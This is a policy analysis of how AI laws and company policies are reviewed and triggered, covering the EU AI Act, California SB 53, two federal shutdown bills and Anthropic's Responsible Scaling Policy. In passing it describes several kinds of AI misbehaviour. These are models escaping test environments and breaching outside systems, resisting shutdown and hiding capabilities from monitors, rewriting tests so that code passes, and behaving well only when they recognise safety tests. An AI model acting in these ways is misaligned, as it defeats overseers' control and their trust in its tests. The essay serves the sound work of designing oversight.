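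The review identified one possible gap, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that these bans did not apply, because image generators don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. It marked several other subjects for monitoring, including financial scams, political disinformation, debt collection and chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support.

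Self-help chatbots show the limits of a yearly review. The Commission found that most of them match none of the listed high-risk uses. They don't obviously belong to any of the eight areas either, which range from biometrics and education to border control. If they belong to none, the Commission can't add them by delegated act, however much evidence it gathers. The Act doesn't require it to reconsider the areas until August 2028.

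The argument that it is too early to judge is only partly convincing. Nobody can know whether the duties on hiring software work until employers and developers have to follow them. But an official can check whether the list omits a dangerous use, because an unlisted use can hurt people whether or not the Act is in force. The Commission found the gap on sexual images this way.

### The Omnibus

Parliament and the Council closed that gap within weeks. The Digital Omnibus bans the sale of AI systems intended to produce such material. It also bans selling systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards, and using any system to produce it. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

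The yearly review probably did not cause this. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, only 27 days after the Commission finished the review, and users of the chatbot Grok had already made the problem notorious. The Omnibus's preamble mentions the duty to keep the bans under review, but gives the widespread use of these systems as the reason for acting. The review's evidence ended in late May 2025, so 18 months passed between the last incident in the data and the start of the bans. A faster review could have given warning much earlier.

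The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for listed uses and a year for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, not to any change in the technology. The amendments did not change the review dates in Article 112. By its August 2028 review, the Commission will therefore have eight months of experience with the duties for listed uses, instead of two years. The duties for products will begin the day the review is due. The Commission could then truthfully say that it is too early to judge.

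It would be better to split the review than to delay all of it to match enforcement. Whether the Act covers the right areas doesn't depend on enforcement, so its scope could be reviewed on the original date and its effects later, once there are some to examine.

The Omnibus went from proposal to law in little more than eight months, which is fast for EU legislation. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The deadline of 2 August surely helped. The original duties for listed uses would have begun that day, six days after the Omnibus came into force, and companies would have had to comply without the standards they were waiting for. The deadline worked much like an expiry date, since doing nothing would have had immediate consequences.

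### The power over the compute threshold

The Commission must amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary, but the Act sets no specific date for reviewing the threshold. Article 112 doesn't single it out, so the first dated review sure to include it is the review of the whole Act in August 2029. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, by then it would be about 119 times what it was when the Act entered into force five years earlier.

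Once the Commission adopts a new threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. This procedure is quick compared with the 15 to 18 months American officials took to adopt some of the agreed changes to their computer export limits, though the Commission does not appear to have used it yet. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the threshold, which makes an outdated threshold less harmful.

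The clause doesn't specify which way the threshold should move. If a better algorithm lets developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a regulator who wants to cover that capability should lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models might raise it, because developers will use the better algorithm to build more capable models. The Commission has to decide whether the threshold is meant to cover a fixed level of danger or only the most advanced models before it can use even precise measurements of algorithmic progress to adjust it.

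### Schrepel's comparison

Legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argues against "future-proof" rules, citing the AI Act's redesign after ChatGPT. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he compares how well eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 can adapt. He scores them on 14 criteria, including whether regulators must collect data, what prompts a revision and who can start one.

About three-quarters of the eight laws require some data collection on their own effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Two of the laws require companies to report in a form that computers can process. Schrepel finds defined indicators in only two, the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor manufacturing. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, an arrangement he calls a single point of failure.

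The Chips Act uses measurable indicators, such as the participation of small firms, access to shared facilities and the flow of venture capital. They show whether a support programme is working, but no one is obliged to change the law if a figure is low.

The AI Act's claim to contain an indicator is weaker. Schrepel points to technological breakthroughs as a ground for revision and to the AI Office's duty to develop a method for evaluating risk. But a signal is informative only if it could have failed to appear. Technology develops every week, so "developments in technology" would justify a review at any time, whether the rules were sound or failing. The phrase is useful guidance on what officials should consider, but it isn't an indicator because it has no unit, data source or threshold for triggering a review.

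In its first yearly review, the European Commission explains that changing the high-risk list requires a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". This test is sensible, but it mostly detects harm that has already begun.

Article 112 does require the four-yearly reports to consider a few things that officials can count: the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the technical standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market, including how many are small. A fall in market entry might show that the rules had become too strict, which incident counts wouldn't reveal, but companies also stay away when investors lose interest or a few large developers dominate. The Act doesn't specify how large a fall should prompt a change.

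Schrepel is also a little too harsh in two places. He writes that the Commission "may" propose revisions, but the official text says "shall, if necessary". The practical difference is small as long as the Commission itself decides what is necessary, but Parliament can at least hold it to a duty. He also writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7 allows both.

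His point about the Commission's monopoly is stronger, though the Omnibus qualifies it. The Commission's proposal contained no ban on generating sexual images, but Parliament and the Council added one. The Commission alone decides when to reopen the Act, so a member state that had seen the gap a year earlier would have had to wait for a proposal. Once the text is open, though, the Commission can't fully control what changes.

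### SB 53's yearly review

SB 53 gives its review to the California Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether to update three definitions:

- "frontier model", now a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- "frontier developer", a company that trains such a model
- "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, which has additional duties

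The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, industry and others. It should also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict. Outsiders can check test results more easily than training compute, which they can only estimate, but test results don't exist until the model does. Because the law favours early and simple definitions, the department will probably lean towards keeping some kind of compute threshold, even though compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability.

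More seriously, the list of definitions omits "critical safety incident", which state officials found too narrow to cover the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A yearly review that followed the statute exactly would recommend whether to change the 10^26 threshold, but it would not have to examine this definition. The department is free to address it anyway, and this year's events give it good reason to.

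The Office of Emergency Services must publish its anonymised incident summaries on the same yearly schedule, and the attorney general must publish similar summaries of whistleblower reports. Neither the department's first recommendations nor either office's first summary appeared to be public in early December 2026.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes the problem behind the law as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. The law requires companies to disclose evidence for later rules and the department to review the definitions every year, which is the closest thing in current AI law to planned adaptation. But the department's first recommendations are due at the same time as the first incident summary, so it can't rely on the published summary for its first review, and nothing requires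 it to use the summaries later. The legislature doesn't have to respond to the recommendations either.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Six weeks before that first review was due, California published a much broader review that no statute required. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and reports that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

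The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from four outside experts, and the governor released it on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- baseline safety standards that the state would set for all AI developers
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
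- broader incident reporting, and tested plans for shutting a model down
- state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The announcement gives two reasons for acting now: dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and a push by companies to use AI to create new AI models. The second reason reflects a worry that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control, which had not yet happened. This makes the announcement a rare case of a government recommending new powers partly on the basis of a leading indicator, although the government had not defined the indicator or set a level for it beforehand.

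OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and the state had detailed recommendations just under four months later. Without review clauses, governments may not always act when they need to, because this response followed an unusually dramatic warning, several companies came forward voluntarily, and the governor chose to respond. A compute threshold that gradually stopped covering dangerous models would produce no such warning, and a different governor could have left the matter to the Department of Technology.

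The recommendations have also not been enacted. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January. The legislature will then have the governor's proposals, the department's recommendations and the first incident summary at about the same time, which is a better occasion for revising the law than the one planned in SB 53.

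### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends their common approach of requiring companies to publish safety commitments and keep to them, on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Under all three laws, large developers write their own safety frameworks and must review them at least once a year, so some of the rules can change without new legislation. But each company also chooses the danger levels in its framework, so it could raise one that its next model was about to cross, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

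The states differ more in how officials can update the law itself. New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and report every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's law also provides for rulemaking, so officials can settle some details without new legislation. Illinois requires independent audits of large developers. An audit can show that a company has broken its commitments, but it doesn't test whether the law covers the right companies or dangers.

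Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would copy California's yearly recommendations on definitions, starting on 1 January 2028, and assign them to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. The Secretary of Commerce could issue rules to implement the law, for example on how much a developer must change a model before new duties apply. This improves on California's arrangement because the secretary, who would receive the recommendations, would have some power to act on them. But the forum's account does not suggest that the secretary would have to respond.

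The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the bar to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If Congress passed the draft in that form, California's Department of Technology could be recommending improvements each year to provisions that the state could not enforce. The three-year limit would at least force Congress to decide whether to extend the bar.

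### Which clauses name a measurable signal

| Clause | Who reviews | When | Evidence named | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans and high-risk uses | Commission | Every year | Risk criteria, including extent of use and harm | If the Commission finds it necessary |
| AI Act, areas of use and supervision | Commission | 2028, then every four years | Resources, fines, standards, market entry | If the Commission finds it necessary |
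| AI Act, compute threshold | Commission | No date | Better algorithms and hardware | If the Commission finds it necessary |
| SB 53, definitions | Department of Technology | Every year from 2027 | Recent evidence, other laws, consultation | No |
| SB 53, incident summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Every year from 2027 | Incidents reported by developers and the public | No |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | Developers' reports and filings | No, but officials can make rules |
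| Illinois | Auditors, who review companies and not the law | No known date for reviewing the law | Developers' compliance | No known duty to revise the law |
| Federal draft | Director of CAISI | Every year from 2028 | Whatever bears on the definitions | No, but Commerce can make rules |

Four of these clauses name something that an official could measure. The AI Act's criteria for high-risk uses include how widely a system is used, and the reports it requires every four years must consider market entry. The power to change the compute threshold refers to algorithms and hardware, whose progress researchers already estimate. California's incident summaries will contain counts. None of the four clauses sets a level at which a review must begin or a rule must change, so any of these figures can rise or fall for years without officials having to explain why they did not change the law.

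The event-based triggers in the federal draft apply to companies. The director of CAISI could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident, and auditors might have to issue a supplementary report if a model's unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier finding. Discovering such capabilities would not require anyone to reconsider the law's definitions before the next yearly recommendations.

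## Proposed triggers for AI rules

Several proposals would set the trigger level that current review clauses lack, or come close to doing so, but most would change what a single developer must do rather than the law itself.

### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, described the general form of an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. A company can adopt the commitment voluntarily or a regulator can require it. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because the safeguards are required only once a model has the capability. A sceptic therefore expects to pay for little more than tests.

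Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the standard of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities
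- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person persuaded
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

Karnofsky looked for dangers with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, cost $10 billion by one estimate. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. A danger that cheap safeguards can remove doesn't need a tripwire either, since developers can adopt those safeguards as soon as the danger seems possible. Karnofsky admits that the case for the two hacking tripwires is weaker than for some of the others.

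A model crosses his threshold for AI research if it can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams for about the same total cost. California's November 2026 recommendations set no threshold for self-improving AI, and a legislature could start from this one, which is fairly concrete.

### A tripwire worked through

For the first tripwire, Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

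Nobody can run that experiment, but testers could approximate it by asking novices to carry out a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty, such as working with a pathogen that can't spread between people, and comparing those who have the model with a control group who don't. Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that anyone could realistically run. Most developers use cheaper tests, such as exam questions in biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to be a good adviser, but passing them doesn't show that it can help a novice in a laboratory.

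Suppose 40 novices attempt the task with the model's help and six succeed. That is 15%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Whether the developer must add the safeguards then depends on how the drafter treats doubt. The developer must add them if the commitment takes effect unless the evidence shows a rate below 10%, but not if it takes effect only when the evidence shows a rate above 10%. Proving that a model with a 15% success rate is above the threshold would take about 200 novices, while about 30 novices without a single success would be enough to show that a model is below it.

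Karnofsky favours leaving a buffer, with developers acting when tests suggest that a model is close to the tripwire. They must then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

In Karnofsky's account, the developer does most of the measuring at first, and outside auditors and regulators take a larger part later. The most serious objection is that careful companies would slow down while careless ones carried on. In the short term, Karnofsky proposes an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitment if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model. In the long term, he proposes regulation that binds everyone. In 2024 he thought policymakers might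 be able to write proven commitments into law within about two years. The state laws passed since then still let each developer choose its own danger levels.

### A treaty with the same structure

Otto Barten, director of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed an international trigger in *Time* in November 2024. Under his Conditional AI Safety Treaty, at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten would let the government institutes that test AI models decide how close is too close, because they have the expertise and are independent of the developers.

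As with a company's commitment, a government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing. But the country with the most advanced models would lose most from a halt, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the institutes' finding. Barten replies that governments that had signed would have an interest in checking one another and in preventing uncontrollable AI from being built elsewhere. That would help deter cheating after a halt has begun, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement over whether to begin one. The Montreal Protocol avoids a similar deadlock by letting a large majority tighten controls for every member, but the leading AI powers would probably be reluctant to accept such a rule.

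The choice of institutes also carries some risk, because governments can change an institute's focus. Since Barten wrote, both the British and the American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

### What happened when Anthropic tried it

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched each set of capabilities with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In May 2025 the company activated level 3 for its most capable models. Level 3 included software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model weights.

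According to Anthropic (2026), the policy made the company develop stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.

Anthropic's first reason was that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

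Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The think tank RAND has described a standard of security that would stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Finally, Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was too ambiguous, and by early 2026 the federal government was more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

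Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Such a declaration would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. The table is based on their comparison.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Promised, with an escape clause | No promise |
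| Level 3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Protection of weights against state hackers | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | Published every three to six months |

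The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Critics replied that a promise is worthless if the company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes expensive. Some said people had relied on the promise, even when choosing where to work. Others pointed to the financial interests of those who made the decision. Karnofsky, who led the revision, is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in his 2024 paper. Anthropic could answer that the promise had always been conditional. The first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But that clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic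 failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not GovAI's, disliked the revision at first. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering more transparency in return. They also note that Anthropic largely judges its own progress, and that a company which blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, they came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, its existing protections stayed in place, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

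The old policy worked in one important respect, because Anthropic activated level 3 when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. This is the cautious way to treat a success rate between 7% and 29% in the invented trial above. Ambiguous evidence was enough to trigger safeguards that the company could afford, but not enough to make other companies or governments follow. A law that bound every developer in a large market would reduce the competitive problem, though developers elsewhere could still race ahead. It wouldn't make the tests clearer, so legislators would still have to decide how to treat unclear results, and they should probably give that decision to someone who doesn't pay for the safeguards.

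### Statutes that wait for a condition

Some proposals would apply the same idea to whole laws. The legal scholar Martin Skladany suggests that legislatures pass AI statutes now but have them take effect only if a stated condition is met, such as a certain amount of job losses or a certain level of power in AI models. Because the trigger is automatic, this could save the years that legislators often need to pass a law after a problem appears.

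American legislators have used contingent statutes for more than two centuries, and an early one shows how a trigger can be manipulated. In 1810, during the Napoleonic Wars, Congress lifted its restrictions on trade with Britain and France. If either country stopped violating American shipping rights and the other did not follow within three months, the restrictions on the other would return. France announced that it had revoked the offending decrees, and President Madison accepted the claim. The restrictions on Britain returned in 1811, while France went on seizing American ships. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1813, but the trigger was unreliable because France supplied the evidence and had an interest in the outcome. An AI developer that tests its own models is in the same position.

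Job losses are harder for AI companies to manipulate, because government statisticians measure them, but their cause is difficult to identify. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government send people money automatically once the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. On past data, this rule had identified every recession since 1970. Unemployment crossed that threshold in July 2024, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, but no recession began that year. An AI statute would need to separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession or a trade war, and it could miss companies that used AI to avoid hiring people.

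A trigger level set in a statute can also become outdated. A 1970 law extends unemployment benefits in a state when a large enough share of insured workers is claiming them. Over the following decades, the share of unemployed people who claimed benefits fell, which made that level harder to reach, and Congress had to pass temporary extensions in several recessions.

A trigger based on model power would have all the weaknesses of compute thresholds and benchmarks. More fundamentally, legislators would be writing detailed duties for a technology they hadn't seen. If the EU had passed a contingent version of its 2021 draft AI Act, the law could have taken effect after ChatGPT's release with no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators could reduce this risk by updating the statute before it takes effect and by keeping it simple, for example by having it create an agency with money and the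 power to make rules. A simple benefit for people who lose their jobs would also go out of date more slowly than a technical safety standard.

### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, proposes automatability triggers, which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The rule would take effect once automation had pushed the cost of compliance below a set level.

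Suppose a safety report takes 2,000 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, and its public benefit is worth $50,000. The report costs $200,000, so a rule requiring it isn't worth having. If AI can do a share *s* of the work at negligible cost, the report's cost falls to $200,000 × (1 − *s*), which is below $50,000 once *s* exceeds 75%. A legislature could therefore pass the rule now and have it take effect when an official certifies that AI tools have reached that level. The certification would need a practical test, such as whether a tool could produce accurate reports from several companies' real records with no more than 500 hours of human work on each.

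This would help with rules that are useful but too expensive, and small companies would gain most because they have fewer staff to spare. It would also give opponents of regulation a reason to accept a rule in advance. But a model might be able to help someone make a weapon long before another can complete the developer's safety report, and the rule would have no effect in the meantime. Some costs also won't fall much. AI can write up a six-month laboratory trial, but it can't make the novices in the trial learn faster or remove the cost of delaying a product.

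These objections are strong against delaying a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because its benefit could exceed its cost even if people did all the work by hand. They matter less for routine record-keeping rules. A deadline for the rule to take effect would prevent indefinite delay, and independently checking a sample of the reports would guard against tools that produce convincing but false ones.

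### Emergency powers

Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would let the federal government order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
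|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing for development worth more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any that has trained, or begun to train, such a model |
| Condition for an order | A "covered incident" has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
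| Harm in figures | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, for one of four kinds of incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, and renewable |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation |

Only one of the four kinds of incident in the Kill Switch Act requires harm. It covers unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other three are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down; hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system; and loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill excludes incidents that happen during red-teaming (testing in which people deliberately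 provoke failures) or other structured testing.

The trigger levels are badly matched, because ten deaths is a late warning but a single case of an AI agent pursuing an unintended goal could be trivial. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. On a literal reading, the company would have to report each such case within 15 days, even if there were thousands. The Secretary could ignore these reports, since issuing an order is optional and any order must be proportionate, but they would make the serious reports harder to find.

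Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can order a shutdown only after finding that an incident has already occurred. Tests showing that a released model could guide novices through making a weapon would not be enough on their own if nobody had yet used it to do so. The bill mentions "a credible risk" of an incident only in telling the Secretary to consider requiring that companies be able to respond to one by slowing or restricting their systems.

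The FRONTIER Act could allow earlier action. Its figures describe the size of the catastrophe the government wants to prevent, and the Secretary of Commerce may act when such a catastrophe is only impending. But the bill doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be, or which measurement would show that it was near. The Secretary would have to judge the evidence in each case, and an incident is likely to be more convincing than a test score. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods the department has published. If the department published a test and a threshold in advance, the power would work much more like an if-then commitment, but the section on emergency orders doesn't require the department to do so.

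The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would then have to consider an emergency order but would not be required to issue one.

The two bills also differ in how well they would cover a case like OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the Kill Switch Act excludes testing and covers systems offered to others. One could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The drafters almost certainly didn't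 have this case in mind, since the copy of the bill on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power extends to development and internal use, so it could apply to an unreleased model.

Suddenly shutting down an AI system could harm the people who depend on it, and a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection against both. It directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require that companies be able to switch to a backup or an earlier version. A company can appeal a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and the appeal fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The FRONTIER Act is more protective because its orders expire and the Secretary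 must justify them at a hearing if the developer asks for one.

Each bill also provides for reviewing some of its own definitions. The Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary update the definitions of which companies and systems it covers every year. This update leaves out the definition of an incident, as does California's yearly review under SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computation. This restriction protects small companies from new burdens, but it means Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

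Neither bill has passed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins in January.

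The FRONTIER Act went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and add provisions on containing AI, in response to the OpenAI incident. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let them keep stricter laws. The revised bill's text had not appeared by the end of November.

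### Re-assessing one model or company

A developer's safety assessment can go out of date even while the law remains current. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examine how American and European rules treat AI systems that companies use only internally. One gap they identify is that an assessment describes a system at a single moment, but the company keeps changing the system. Regulators also know less about these systems than the company does, and some rules leave it unclear whether internal systems are covered at all.

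A re-assessment trigger would require a new assessment when something important changes. For a model used inside the company, that change could be a new permission. A model that suggests code for a person to check is less dangerous than the same model with authority to change the company's training software overnight. The developer could record each permission in a log for an auditor to inspect. Limiting the trigger to a short list of especially risky permissions would keep the number of assessments manageable. The list could include access to model weights, training software and security controls. Companies change their internal systems every day, so without such a limit, frequent assessments would slow research and overload auditors.

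A company can update a public AI product without telling its users. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Anyone relying on a safety test of the March version would have had little reason to assume it still applied to the June version.

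Outsiders can detect such changes by asking a model the same questions every day. Suppose it agrees with a user's false belief in 620 of 1,000 test conversations one day and 680 the next. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 200 comparisons, so a regulator who tested daily would get roughly two false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Repeating the test before ordering an assessment would remove nearly all of them and would take little extra work.

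Like the June draft it grew out of, the FRONTIER Act would allow extra assessments after a critical safety incident and require auditors to report when unexpected capabilities undermine an earlier finding. It would also allow an extra assessment after a substantial modification to a model. An auditor would have seven days to report that a finding no longer held. The developer would then have 21 days to send the Under Secretary its plan for responding, along with the auditor's opinion of that plan.

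The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is partly circular, because a substantial modification calls for an assessment but is itself defined partly by the need for one. The definition might also miss extra training that made a model more deceptive without adding any feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more exact criteria, and could cover such training by including changes in a model's behaviour.

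These triggers test whether a model still meets the rules, but they don't test whether the rules are still right. Suppose auditors withdraw their approval of six models in a year, and five of them have learned to recognise safety tests and behave well during them. Each developer might repair its model and pass a new assessment. But if the rules accept good test results as proof of safety, the rules are at fault, and the next model could also pass by recognising the tests.

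One provision of the FRONTIER Act comes close to making this connection. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules under which an auditor loses its licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete. That finding concerns how officials and auditors judge models generally, but the consequence falls only on the auditor. A better clause would also make the Under Secretary check whether other auditors use the same methods and whether the government's own requirements depend on them. A single well-documented case should be enough to start that check. Few developers would meet the bill's test for the largest companies ($5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years), so the methods could fall out of use before a statistical trend appeared.

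## Whether regulators should bind themselves in advance

The argument for pre-committed triggers has five premises:

1. Some signals appear early enough for a regulator to use them.
2. Someone can measure those signals honestly, even once a legal duty depends on them.
3. People can agree on a response more easily before an event than after it.
4. Governments will keep the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.
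5. A prompt review leads to better rules.

A trigger can still be useful if some of these conditions are only partly met. For example, a late warning is better than none. But if companies can manipulate the measurement, a trigger may be worse than nothing, because officials will be reassured when it doesn't go off.

### Whether the warning comes in time

With Firestone tyres, Vioxx and the General Motors switch, a usable signal came two to seven years before the recall or withdrawal. Those failures built up slowly, but others are sudden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. The good record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

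A trigger based on accidents would have failed there, but the rubber seals that failed had shown damage after earlier shuttle flights, so a fixed limit on seal damage could have stopped the launch. Predictions can also serve as warnings. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, similarly counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm.

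A trigger saves the time a government would spend deciding whether to look at a rule, but it doesn't solve the harder problem, which is getting a legislature to vote quickly after the warning. A 2024 article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, raised the concern that legislation could take another 24 months after a model crossed a danger threshold. If the warning is likely to be short, the legislature has to authorize an agency in advance to act.

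### What happens to a signal once something depends on it

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any indicator that leads to a reward or a penalty.

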